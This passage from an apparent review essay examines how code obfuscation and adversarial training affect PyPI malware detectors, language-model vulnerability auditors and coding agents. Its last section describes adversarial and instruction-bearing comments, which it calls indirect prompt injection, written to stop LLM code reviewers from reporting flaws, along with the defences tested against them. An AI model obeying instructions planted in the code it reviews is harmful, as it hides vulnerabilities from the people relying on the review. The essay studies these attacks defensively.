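| 20% | 246 | 108 | 1,210 | 16.90% |
| 100% | 146 | 208 | 1,219 | 10.70% |

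*Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct. The original detector raises 242 correct alerts and 1,210 false alarms, so its precision is 242 / (242 + 1,210), or one in six. The number of false alarms barely changes between versions because each runs at a false positive rate of about 1%.

A precision of 17% may look strange for a detector with 95% recall in the laboratory. Recall did fall on live data, to 68%, but most of the difference comes from how rare malware is. With m malicious releases, h harmless ones, recall r and false positive rate f,

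precision = r·m / (r·m + f·h)

In MalwareBench, m and h are nearly equal, and the formula gives a precision of about 99%. On PyPI there were about 345 harmless releases for each malicious one. A 1% false positive rate therefore produces about 3.4 false alarms per malicious release, while the detector catches only 68% of malicious releases. Even perfect recall would have raised precision only to about 23%.

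### The cost of too much adversarial training

The version trained on all the altered packages caught 96 fewer malicious releases than the detector with no adversarial training. The order in which Montaruli and colleagues added the packages may explain the decline. They ranked the altered packages by the model's score and started with the highest, so the 20% version trained on malware that still looked suspicious, and the packages that looked most harmless came last. To classify those as malicious, a model has to give high scores to features that ordinary packages share. The threshold then has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, and real malware with middling scores falls below it. The results fit this explanation, since the version trained on 90% of the altered packages still caught 220 malicious releases and most of the decline came with the final tenth.

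The benefit of the 20% version is much less certain. It was the only one of the ten adversarially trained versions that beat the original, and it did so by four releases. Montaruli and colleagues chose 20% because it did best on this same stream of uploads, so the comparison favours it.

A second stream, from spring 2025, is a fairer test. The original detector caught 147 of its 216 malicious releases, and the adversarially trained one caught 153. When Montaruli and colleagues added the 2024 uploads to the training data, the counts rose to 167 and 180. Adversarial training improved detection both times, but adding newer real packages improved it more.

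The choice of features again mattered more than adversarial training in the 2024 stream. With SAP's original features and no adversarial training, XGBoost caught 156 of the 354 malicious releases. The added features raised this to 242, and adversarial training then raised it to 246. On altered malware in the laboratory, adversarial training helped more. The added features raised recall from 14.00% to 24.30%, and adversarial training then raised it to 86.81%. Someone who looked only at the laboratory results would therefore put most of the effort into adversarial training, which helped less against the malware then arriving on PyPI.

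### Obfuscated and plain malware

Together, the original detector and the retrained 20% version found 254 malicious releases in the 2024 stream. Of these, 66 (26%) used at least one of the obfuscation patterns that the features cover, and 31 used more than one. The original detected 59 of the 66, and the retrained version detected 65. Among the 188 packages without these patterns, the original detected two more than the retrained version.

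| | Both caught | Only the original caught | Only the retrained caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated | 58 | 1 | 7 |
| Plain | 176 | 7 | 5 |

Montaruli and colleagues think adversarial training makes the model fit obfuscated packages too closely, at the expense of plain ones. The gain on obfuscated malware looks real, though it is based on eight packages. The loss on plain malware is seven against five, which could easily be chance. The 100% version is better evidence of a trade-off.

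The 26% is also a rough estimate of how common obfuscation is. Both models missed another 100 malicious releases, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were obfuscated, so the share among all 354 could be from 19% to 47%. The figure also excludes renaming and useless code, because the patterns match only encoded or split strings, a few similar tricks with data, and rewritten calls.

In the spring 2025 stream, 40 of the 92 malicious packages that the final detector caught at a stricter threshold were obfuscated. All 40 used Base64 or a related encoding. Six also used hexadecimal encoding, two reordered their data, and one rewrote a call in a simple way. Attackers on PyPI were using the plainest of the six transformations and almost none of the others, which explains why a defence against all six made little difference to live detection. The defence could matter more if attackers started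 using the other transformations.

### Why PyPI dropped its own scanner

PyPI introduced a malware scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. Vu, Newman and Meyers spoke to PyPI's administrators and report in *Hunting malware on package repositories* that false alarms matter more to a registry than missed malware. PyPI's administrators have described even a false positive rate of 0.01% as unacceptably high.

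The pilot's rules came nowhere near that. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran them on 18,137 packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*. The rules caught almost all the malware but also flagged 8,422 of the harmless packages, about 88%. The harmless packages were popular ones, which tend to set off more alarms than average, but no team of volunteers could work with a rate close to that.

Outside researchers now do most of the scanning of PyPI packages and report what they find. Reports from trusted people can trigger an automatic quarantine. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). The researchers now do much of the work of sorting through false alarms before they file a report.

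### One detector at two thresholds

Montaruli and colleagues argue that the same detector can suit both a registry and a company if each chooses its own threshold. For the registry case, they acted as a PyPI maintainer and screened 91,949 releases over 37 days in spring 2025, limiting false positives to 0.1%. The table shows the results that other limits would have given on the same releases. The last column shows how many more false alarms there are than in the row above for each additional malicious release caught.

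| Limit on false positives | Malware caught, of 216 | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.75% | |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.18% | 3 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.73% | 8 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.10% | 523 |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.75% | 1,527 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught about 2.5 malicious releases and raised 2.2 false alarms a day, but it missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases. Montaruli and colleagues allow a minute for each alert and estimate that the false alarms would take 15 minutes a week, within the 20 minutes that PyPI's maintainers say they can spare. However, maintainers have to check every alert because they don't know in advance which are false. With about 33 alerts a week, that would take about 33 minutes. The false positive rate is also ten times the 0.01% that the administrators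 already consider too high.

Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% nearly doubles the number of malicious releases detected, with eight more false alarms for each additional detection. Above 1%, that ratio rises steeply. A rate of 10% would be unworkable for a registry, as it would produce almost 250 false alarms a day.

The company in the second trial had far fewer packages to watch than PyPI does. It gave Montaruli and colleagues a list of 584 Python packages that its products depended on, and these had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. With the threshold that had flagged 10% of harmless uploads on PyPI, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. This is 2.9% of the releases, so the detector wrongly flagged the company's packages less often than PyPI uploads in general.

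No one attacked any of those packages during the trial, so the trial could not measure recall. The paper reports an accuracy of 97.12%, but this is only the share of harmless releases that the detector did not flag, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 100%.

The same threshold's 91% recall on PyPI may not carry over to a company either. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, but a company's dependencies are established ones, which an attacker has to hijack. Many of the detector's features are totals for the whole package, so a few malicious lines in a large, otherwise benign package would barely change them.

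In the incident that prompted the report, attackers used a stolen access token to publish malicious versions of litellm, a package that programmers install 15 to 20 million times a week. PyPI received the first report of the malware after 1 hour and 19 minutes and quarantined the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Montaruli and colleagues' detector needs a fraction of a second per package, so it could in principle have raised an alert more than an hour before the first report. Attacks on npm have also exploited trust in established packages.

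PyPI also recommends that programmers set their installation tools to ignore any release less than, say, three days old, a defence that needs no classifier and gives others time to find the malware. PyPI reported that in 2025 it handled 92% of malware reports within a day of receiving them. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, unless the programmer makes an exception for them.

### MalGuard's milder robustness test

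Six months before this study, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *MALGUARD* that their own detector for PyPI resisted attack well. MalGuard builds a graph of which functions in a package call which others, and uses the *centrality* of each sensitive call (how well connected it is in the graph) as a feature. The simplest measure of centrality divides a function's number of direct connections by the maximum possible.

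In their main test, Gao and colleagues copied between one and five source files from harmless packages into each malicious one. The worst of their four models still had an F1 score of 91.1%, and F1 stayed above 84% with up to ten files. The scores seem to have stayed high because the copied files had no connection to the malicious code, so the sensitive calls remained prominent in their own part of the graph.

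This test was much easier than the one Montaruli and colleagues set. Gao and colleagues chose the files at random and didn't search for those that would mislead the model most. They also retrained their models after adding the files, so 91.1% is the result for a detector that had already adapted to the attack. A detector in use would face the altered packages before any such retraining. The test also included no renaming, string encoding or rewritten calls, so the two studies don't contradict each other. In another test, random noise in the feature values lowered the F1 score of MalGuard's XGBoost version to 75.7%.

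In a test on live data, MalGuard flagged 144 of 64,348 new packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. That is a precision of 78% at a false positive rate of about 0.05%. The precision is somewhat better than the 69% in the first row of the threshold table, although the two detectors ran on different weeks of uploads. Gao and colleagues don't know how much malware MalGuard missed, so its recall on these packages is unknown.

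### An independent test with an ordinary obfuscator

In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested MalGuard and SAP, which Montaruli and colleagues used as the starting point for their detector, on obfuscated packages. They ran about 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless packages through a standard tool that renames variables, flattens control flow and encodes strings. Unlike Montaruli and colleagues' attack, this obfuscation treated both classes alike and didn't target any model.

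| Detector | Recall, ordinary → obfuscated | Precision, ordinary → obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| SAP, random forest | 79.30% → 46.88% | 98.27% → 76.25% |
| SAP, XGBoost | 35.30% → 37.08% | 92.89% → 70.96% |
| MalGuard, random forest | 80.30% → 62.92% | 100% → 100% |
| MalGuard, XGBoost | 79.30% → 59.94% | 100% → 99.68% |
| GuardDog | 82.20% → 78.77% | 91.54% → 97.16% |

MalGuard missed more malware but still raised almost no false alarms. SAP also lost precision, as we would expect from a model that treats signs of obfuscation as signs of malice. GuardDog's rules held up best. Their recall of around 80% was far higher than the 6.63% in Montaruli and colleagues' test, mainly because here they could flag about 8% of the ordinary harmless packages instead of 1%.

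Guo, Song and colleagues blame the renaming for the trained models' failures. The tool replaces names with random 32-character strings, which raised the entropy of identifiers from 2.8 to 4.9 in their example. This could well explain SAP's results, since SAP uses entropy, but it explains MalGuard's poorly, since MalGuard's features are the centrality values of calls. The same tool also encoded strings and restructured the code, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of renaming either.

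Their own system, IntelGuard, caught 97.31% of the obfuscated malware. It gives a language model the code around each sensitive call, together with similar cases from published threat reports and the experts' reasoning about them. The reports seem to matter a lot. Without them, GPT-4o-mini missed 84.86% of the obfuscated malware, and GPT-4o flagged 62.12% of the obfuscated harmless packages. But IntelGuard's false positive rate on ordinary packages was 0.5%, which would mean about 460 false alarms on the 91,949 releases of spring 2025, compared with 81 for Montaruli and colleagues' detector at its stricter setting.

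Wang and colleagues' PyFEX avoids having to read obfuscated code by running it. Its modified Python interpreter runs both branches of each condition, so malware can't hide its behaviour just by detecting a test environment. When a step fails, for instance because the attacker's server is offline, the interpreter supplies a stand-in object and continues. A language model then classifies the program from a record of what it did. In 90 days on PyPI, PyFEX found 212 unreported malicious packages, which had been downloaded more than 91,000 times in total.

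## Language-model code auditors tested on nineteen obfuscation techniques

The obfuscation tests on Python packages changed names, strings and control flow together, so they couldn't show which change hurt performance. Li and colleagues sorted nineteen techniques into layout, data-flow and control-flow classes and tested them in twelve separate groups. However, the language models in their experiment were looking for vulnerabilities, not malware. A *vulnerability* is a mistake that an attacker could exploit, usually in code whose author meant no harm.

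The results are useful evidence of how well a model follows code after each kind of change, but the error rates don't apply to malware classifiers. An auditor has to name a specific mistake, while a malware classifier judges what a whole program is for and may treat the obfuscation itself as a sign of malice. The two tasks are easy to confuse. Böke and Torka (2025) describe *Digital Camouflage* as a test of malware detection, but they used 20 vulnerable and 20 secure C functions.

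### Files, models and scores

Li and colleagues collected 565 vulnerable files written in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for contracts that run on a blockchain. GPT-4o rewrote every file once for each group of techniques, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They gave the original and rewritten files to 15 models. Those with published sizes ranged from 7 to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, audited a small selection.

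Another language model graded each audit from 1 to 4:

- 1 if the audit reported no vulnerability
- 2 if it reported only wrong ones
- 3 if it reported exactly the right one
- 4 if it reported the right one along with others

A score of 3 or 4 counts as success. Li and colleagues describe this as identifying both the flaw's type and location, but their formal definition requires only the type. An audit that lists five types of vulnerability therefore succeeds if one of them is correct. The test included no harmless files, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

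### Renaming against virtualisation

The table gives the percentage of files on which a model succeeded, for five of the 60 combinations of model and language. R1 and V3 are DeepSeek's two large models. The last column gives the average change from the original, in percentage points.

| Change | Class | R1, Solidity | R1, C++ | R1, C | V3, Python | GPT-4o, Python | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
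| None | | 78 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 27 | |
| Meaningless names | Layout | 75 | 18 | 24 | 28 | 20 | −3.4 |
| Comments deleted | Layout | 79 | 20 | 35 | 29 | 25 | +1.2 |
| Formatting disrupted | Layout | 79 | 23 | 27 | 31 | 27 | +1.0 |
| Loops and conditions rewritten | Layout | 77 | 17 | 20 | 29 | 23 | −3.2 |
| Inline assembly | Layout | 74 | 10 | 28 | 24 | 13 | −6.6 |
| Calls to another language | Layout | 80 | 7 | 16 | 19 | 11 | −9.8 |
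| Constants disguised | Data flow | 77 | 17 | 23 | 25 | 20 | −4.0 |
| Data regrouped or moved | Data flow | 77 | 18 | 28 | 29 | 28 | −0.4 |
| Values fetched indirectly | Data flow | 74 | 20 | 29 | 28 | 25 | −1.2 |
| Junk code and fake conditions | Control flow | 76 | 17 | 26 | 21 | 23 | −3.8 |
| Flattening | Control flow | 81 | 24 | 30 | 26 | 20 | −0.2 |
| Virtualisation | Control flow | 74 | 5 | 5 | 19 | 18 | −12.2 |

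Deleting comments and disrupting the formatting did not lower scores on average. Renaming lowered scores by a few points, though it helped V3 with Python while hurting GPT-4o on the same files. Small differences mean little because one C++ file is worth 1.2 points, so R1's six-point loss after renaming amounts to about five files.

Virtualisation was the most effective technique. It replaces the program's logic with a list of instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter that carries them out. In the tax function from the first section, the multiplication would become a number in a list, and a reader would have to consult the interpreter to learn that the number means "multiply". Li and colleagues put virtualisation's attack success rate at about 80% on C and C++. R1 correctly identified about 20 of the 84 original C++ files, but only four after virtualisation.

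Mixing languages came second, with a reported success rate of about 75%. One version inserts *inline assembly*, low-level instructions close to those a processor runs. The other moves part of the work into a second language and calls it from the first. The paper classes both as layout changes, alongside renaming, although they alter much more than readability. Control-flow changes vary just as widely in their effect. Flattening is almost harmless in these five columns, while virtualisation is the most harmful technique of all. A technique's class therefore does little to predict how much harm it will do. The number of steps a reader has to work through to recover the original logic may be a better guide.

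Some of virtualisation's effect may come from the rewriting itself removing vulnerabilities. For example, a C program that reads past the end of an array might stop doing so once an interpreter handles the array. Checking 6,780 rewritten files by hand is a lot of work, and the paper reports no test that triggered the vulnerabilities after rewriting. V3 flagged 70% of the original C++ files and all of the virtualised ones, while OpenAI's o3-mini flagged 55% and 94%. Some of these reports may have described real faults in the new interpreter, and such reports would still score 2.

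*Beyond True or False* (2026) avoids part of this problem by marking the lines that caused each vulnerability and keeping them unchanged while applying 26 kinds of rewriting to the surrounding code. GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 still reasoned less accurately about the altered code, so changing the surrounding code alone can mislead a model.

### Which language was most sensitive

Li and colleagues conclude that Solidity was the most sensitive language, because 10.7% of its cases went from success to failure, compared with 8.4% for C. They suggest that models have seen less Solidity in training. But these percentages include cases where the models had already failed on the original code, which could not go from success to failure. The next table gives losses (success to failure) as a share of the successes on original code, and gains (failure to success) as a share of the failures. It combines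 the paper's figures for all 15 models and all 12 groups of changes.

| Language | Types of vulnerability | Success on original code | Successes lost | Failures gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 9 | 58% | 18% | 19% |
| C++ | 35 | 19% | 48% | 8% |
| Python | 89 | 17% | 44% | 8% |
| C | 119 | 15% | 58% | 8% |

On this measure Solidity was the least sensitive to losses and C the most, so the pattern that the training-data suggestion was meant to explain largely disappears. The Solidity task may have been easier. Its contracts averaged 35 lines and had only nine types of vulnerability, so a model that listed several likely types would often include the right one, however the code had been obfuscated.

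### Why obfuscation sometimes seemed to help

The gains in the last column are the paper's most surprising result. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation can remove misleading surface cues, so the model focuses on the vulnerability. This could happen if a function called `safe_copy` did not copy safely, because obfuscation would replace the reassuring name with a meaningless one.

Another explanation is that models report more vulnerabilities when code looks strange. Qwen2.5-14B's results on Python allow a rough test:

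| Python files | Flagged as vulnerable | Right type reported | Right type, as a share of flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 14% | 29% |
| Meaningless names | 77% | 21% | 27% |
| Comments deleted | 62% | 17% | 27% |
| Formatting disrupted | 72% | 19% | 26% |
| Virtualised | 78% | 20% | 26% |

Renaming raised the model's success rate by half, but the model also flagged many more files, and a slightly smaller share of its flags were correct. The apparent improvement could come entirely from flagging more files, much as some of the JavaScript detectors flagged harmless scripts after obfuscation.

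This can't account for every gain. V3 flagged all the original Solidity contracts, so it couldn't flag more, yet its success rate rose from 83% to 88% without comments. It may have reasoned better without them, or it may have listed more vulnerability types per contract. Testing repaired versions of the same files would have helped distinguish these explanations, because a model that was merely more inclined to report vulnerabilities would flag those too.

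The lack of harmless files also weakens the paper's finding that obfuscation barely affects a model's ability to detect *whether* code is vulnerable. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 99% of the original Python files, but because all of them were vulnerable, a program that flagged every file would have scored 100%.

### Model size and reasoning

Li and colleagues report that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters are much less stable under obfuscation, and that increasing size beyond 8 billion brings little further benefit. Only two of the models tested were below that size, both 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from other features of those two models. They also contradict this finding in their summary of the same results, where they state that larger models lose correct answers more often than smaller ones.

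The second pattern could arise because a model that succeeds on few of the original files has little room to do worse. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 8% of the original C files (about 11), while R1 succeeded on 29%. Le and colleagues saw the same effect in their output-prediction test. Flattening lowered their strongest model's accuracy from 63.8% to 57.0%, while a model that started at 5.2% stayed near that level.

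More capable models are not reliably more robust. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict a program's output. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to about 76%, both when variables were renamed and when the programs had other harmless changes. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model from the same company, started at 97.20% and stayed above 87%. GPT-5.2 was an exception, since renaming lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points on average across the models.

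A *reasoning model* works through a problem in writing before it answers. Li and colleagues say such models do better than ordinary ones on original code but, in the Qwen and Llama families, lose more correct answers when the code is obfuscated. They call this a trade-off between reasoning and generalisation. Their main results table doesn't support the claim about original code. In 24 comparisons on such code, covering six pairs of models in four languages, the reasoning model did better than its ordinary counterpart in eight, worse in 13 and equally well in three.

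The second half of the claim may still be true, but it doesn't hold for DeepSeek's two models on virtualised C. R1, the reasoning model, fell from 29% to 5%, and V3 fell from 17% to 1%, so V3 lost a larger share of its successes. Most of the other reasoning models were Qwen and Llama models further trained on R1's output, so any weakness in them might come from that training rather than from reasoning itself.

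### Coding agents on a few difficult files

Copilot and Codex usually did better than the plain models, both before and after obfuscation. But Li and colleagues gave them only ten files per language, five on which obfuscation had hurt the other models most and five on which it had helped most, so one file changes a group's result by 20 percentage points. Codex succeeded on all five Solidity contracts in the first group, but on only two after inline assembly was inserted.

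The paper describes the agents as substantially more robust than plain models, but elsewhere describes the two as having almost identical rates of lost and gained answers. Five files chosen for their extreme results aren't enough to determine which description is right. An agent that had never seen these files would probably do better than the earlier models on the first group, simply because those files were chosen for the earlier models' failures.

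### The same question with newer agents

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models and a stricter measure of success. The agents read the source code of real open-source projects and had to write an input that would crash the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. The researchers also confirmed that the known crashing input still worked after each change to the code. In this study the defender obfuscates the code, hoping to slow down an attacker's agent, but the technical question is the same.

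Six conventional changes lowered the average success rate from 32.8% to 26.9% across nine combinations of model and agent software. For GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, some of the changes were far more harmful:

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Comments removed | 53.3% |
| Dead code inserted | 46.7% |
| Identifiers renamed | 30.0% |
| All three changes | 33.3% |

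Renaming reduced this agent's successes by more than half, a far larger effect than in the 2025 results. The names may explain part of the difference. A language model chose them to fit the surrounding code, and Zhu and colleagues found them more misleading than names produced by fixed rules. An agent searching a large project may also depend on names to decide which files to open, whereas the earlier models received one short file.

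Ordinary reorganisation lowered success rates even more. Zhu and colleagues collected 21 kinds of change that programmers often make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and these reduced the average success rate to 19.1%. Claude Mythos 5.2 kept only 44.7% of its original success rate. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol which change they had made and let it rewrite the code first, it regained an average of 25.9 points after conventional changes but only 3.5 after the changes programmers often make. Conventional renaming can therefore lower success rates a lot and still be easy to undo.

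More reasoning helped mainly on unaltered code. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 20.0% of the original tasks with reasoning switched off and 63.3% with high effort. On the altered code, its success rate never exceeded 33.2%, even at maximum effort. This fits the idea that reasoning models lose more under obfuscation because they start from higher success rates on unaltered code.

Improvements were rare, and for six of the nine combinations, none of the 21 changes raised the success rate. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 16.7% to 26.7% when a change added locks around shared data, but each change covered only 17 or 18 codebases. An agent can't produce a working crash by listing more types of vulnerability, so the rarity of gains here makes me more doubtful of the gains in the 2025 study.

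Studies of other agents disagree about renaming. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested agents on security puzzles and found that renaming every identifier had little effect overall, while a packaged Python obfuscator made the puzzles much harder. According to *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), robustness depends jointly on the model, the codebase and the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model act as an agent. A model that is robust in one scaffold can be the most fragile in another. The study by Zhu and colleagues found a milder scaffold effect for GPT-6 Sol. Its success rate on original code ranged from 20.0% to 53.3% across three scaffolds, but it kept 55% to 61% of that rate in each after the programmers' changes.

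### Evidence from malicious code

There seems to be no comparable breakdown of the three classes for malware verdicts by language models. The closest work is *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026), which hid an internet address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs, as malware might hide the address of its author's server, and asked commercial models to find it. It used 12 increasingly difficult levels of concealment. The models did well against renaming and simple encoding but badly against encryption. The encrypted programs contained the key and the decryption routine but, as with virtualisation, the model had to work through a procedure to recover the hidden information.

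*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for malware verdicts without added obfuscation. Its 13 models had average F1 scores from 0.40 to 0.99 on a sample with only ten malicious packages. On a larger set of malicious packages, F1 averaged 0.69 for identifying the general category of behaviour and 0.48 for identifying the specific signs of it. Model size had no meaningful association with how well a model identified those signs, but they were harder to identify in longer packages.

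Guo, Song and colleagues tested language models' verdicts on whether obfuscated packages were malicious. Without the threat reports that their system retrieves, a model was right 52.82% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini mainly missed malware, while GPT-4o mainly raised false alarms, so a test containing only malicious files would have exposed GPT-4o-mini's weakness but made GPT-4o look robust.

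## Language-model reviewers and misleading comments

Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a language model reads them along with the code. Li and colleagues found that deleting comments barely changed how well language models spotted vulnerabilities. A false comment might do more harm than a missing one, as false names often do.

An attacker can write a comment that misdescribes the code. For example, a comment above the tax function from the first section might call the result an average. This could mislead a hurried programmer as well as a model, though either could find the mistake by reading the function. A comment can also contain instructions telling the model what to do or conclude. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) uses the term *indirect prompt injection* for instructions that an attacker hides in data, such as an email or source code, that an AI system later processes.

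Comments that misdescribe the code and comments that give the model instructions both leave the program's behaviour unchanged, but only the first kind is strictly a readability-level change. Readability-level features help a person understand a program, and a false description misuses them to mislead. An instruction to the model doesn't describe the program, and a person would ignore it or become suspicious. It can work only because language models cannot reliably separate the content they process from the instructions they are meant to follow, as ESET explained in 2026. The same instruction might also work in an email that contains no code.

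Some comments fall in between. A claim that an expert has already approved the code can be true or false, but it concerns the code's history, so a reviewer can't check it by reading the code.

### A hundred flawed programs and eight models

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether comments could stop a language model from reporting a vulnerability. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, and changed only the comments. Some versions had no comments, some had accurate ones, and others had comments that misdescribed the code. The main test used adversarial comments, which combined false claims about safety with instructions to the reviewer. An answer counted as a success if it contained a keyword for the flaw.

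The last two columns count the programs on which the adversarial comments changed the result.

| Model | Programs compared | Found, no comments | Found, adversarial comments | Flaws lost | Flaws gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 100 | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
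| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 75 | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 100 | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Thornton calls the first five models commercial, and the last three are open models that Thornton ran locally. Thornton puts the gap between the two groups before any attack at 20 to 40 percentage points, though the closest pair is 17 points apart and the furthest 43. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than the comments, which changed no model's detection rate by more than five points.

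The adversarial comments did two things at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misdescription. Thornton tested the commercial models with comments that only misdescribed the code, and all five found slightly fewer flaws than they did without comments, with drops of 0.9 to 4.1 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide, because all five models reviewed the same programs.

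The accurate comments included explicit warnings about the flaw but raised the commercial models' detection rates by at most three points, so the programs were probably too easy for any comment to make much difference.

### What a non-significant result can rule out

Thornton reports that none of the eight changes is statistically significant. The test behind this, McNemar's exact test, ignores every program on which the result stayed the same. If comments had no effect, a changed result should be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like heads or tails. DeepSeek Chat lost one flaw and gained five, and a fair coin tossed six times splits at least that unevenly with probability

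p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.219

This is the lowest p-value of the eight, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

A test like this can easily miss a small effect. Five losses with no gains would give p = 0.0625, so at least six losses are needed for significance at the 0.05 level. If the comments hid a flaw in 5% of programs on average and never revealed one, I calculate that an experiment with 100 programs would produce at least six losses only 38% of the time. If they hid a flaw in 10%, it would do so 94% of the time. Thornton's estimates are higher, at about 80% for the smaller effect (with a looser threshold of 0.10, where I get 56%) and over 99% for the larger one.

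A model whose results change often needs a larger net loss for the difference to be significant. Llama's results changed on 23 programs, so significance would have required at least 17 losses against 6 gains, a net loss of 11 points.

The experiment makes it unlikely that these comments caused a collapse in detection, but it can't show that any one model is immune. Thornton considers a loss of five points important in practice and states that no model approaches it. But Sonar Pro's loss of about four points is fairly close, and its rough 95% interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 11. Combining the eight models gives a more precise estimate. They lost 48 flaws and gained 53 in 773 comparisons, which makes an average loss of much more than two points unlikely, although this is somewhat less certain because the models reviewed the same programs.

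There is less evidence on more elaborate deceptions. Thornton tested three further kinds of misleading comment, but only on the first 30 programs, where losing six detections would lower the rate by 20 percentage points. Those programs were also easier. Without comments, the commercial models found 98% of their flaws, compared with 90.5% in the other 70 programs. Thornton noted that this difference explains most of an apparent rise in detection with the elaborate comments.

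A small net change in detections can also hide real effects. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code fixed and varied the text around it, for example by attributing the code to an expert or a beginner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 12 flaws only with the beginner attribution and 15 only with the expert one, so 27 verdicts changed although the totals differed by just three. Thornton ran each combination once, so we can't tell how many of Llama's 23 changes came from the comments rather than from variation between runs.

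All eight models that Shahriar and colleagues tested were sensitive to such text. Detection and false alarms mostly rose or fell together, so the text made models more or less likely to flag code without making them better at recognising flaws. Thornton's test included no secure programs, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and DeepSeek Chat's four extra detections might just mean that it was flagging more code.

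Thornton also wrote the comments in advance and didn't adjust them to any model. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested an attacker who adapts the comments to the detector, and found that a fixed comment mostly failed while tailored comments mostly succeeded.

### Four defences

Thornton tested four automatic defences on four of the commercial models:

- *Comment stripping* deletes every comment before the review.
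- *Dual-pass analysis* reviews the code with and without comments and keeps whatever either review finds.
- *Static-analysis cross-referencing* gives the model the warnings from a conventional static analyser and asks it to verify them.
- *Anomaly detection* searches comments for about 30 suspicious patterns and warns the model about any matches.

The table gives detection rates in per cent. The last column is the share of earlier misses that each defence recovered.

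| Defence | Overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | Sonar Pro | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 93.0 | 92.0 | |
| Comment stripping | 93.2 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 30% |
| Dual-pass analysis | 96.1 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 35% |
| Static-analysis cross-referencing | 96.9 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 47% |
| Anomaly detection | 95.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 0% |

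The first row isn't a fair baseline because it covers only the main adversarial comments, whereas the defences were tested on several kinds of misleading comment, probably including those on the 30 easier programs. Anomaly detection recovered none of the earlier misses, yet its overall detection rate is 2.6 points above the first row's, which couldn't happen if both rows covered the same inputs. It is also unclear why the recovery rates are shares of 57 earlier misses when the detection rates in the first row imply fewer than 30.

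Comparing the defences with each other is safer. Cross-referencing still ranks first, but it leads dual-pass analysis by only 0.8 points. Cross-referencing also needs one review instead of two.

Dual-pass analysis benefits from giving the model a second attempt, whatever the comments contain. Llama wasn't part of this test, but its earlier results illustrate the effect. It found 72 flaws without comments and another 11 only with adversarial comments, so the two reviews together found 83. Combined results would also include the false alarms from both reviews, which Thornton didn't measure.

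A simpler measure is to tell the model to treat comments as untrusted. Across the five commercial models, this reduced the number of flaws missed because of adversarial comments from 14 to 4. Telling the model to trace data through the program in a fixed sequence of steps reduced it only to 10, perhaps because this makes it harder to notice flaws that don't fit the sequence.

### Why a static analyser's warnings helped

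A warning names a suspected flaw and a line, so the model only has to check that suspicion instead of searching the whole program for anything that might be wrong. Thornton credits the result to this change of task, and it would explain how the model found flaws it had previously missed for reasons unrelated to comments.

The test also suited this defence unusually well. Thornton had used static analysers to confirm that all 100 flaws were detectable, so the right warning should have been available each time. A model that repeated every warning unchecked would then have scored close to 100%. The experiment doesn't show how the model and analyser together perform on flaws the analyser misses, or how many false warnings the model would reject.

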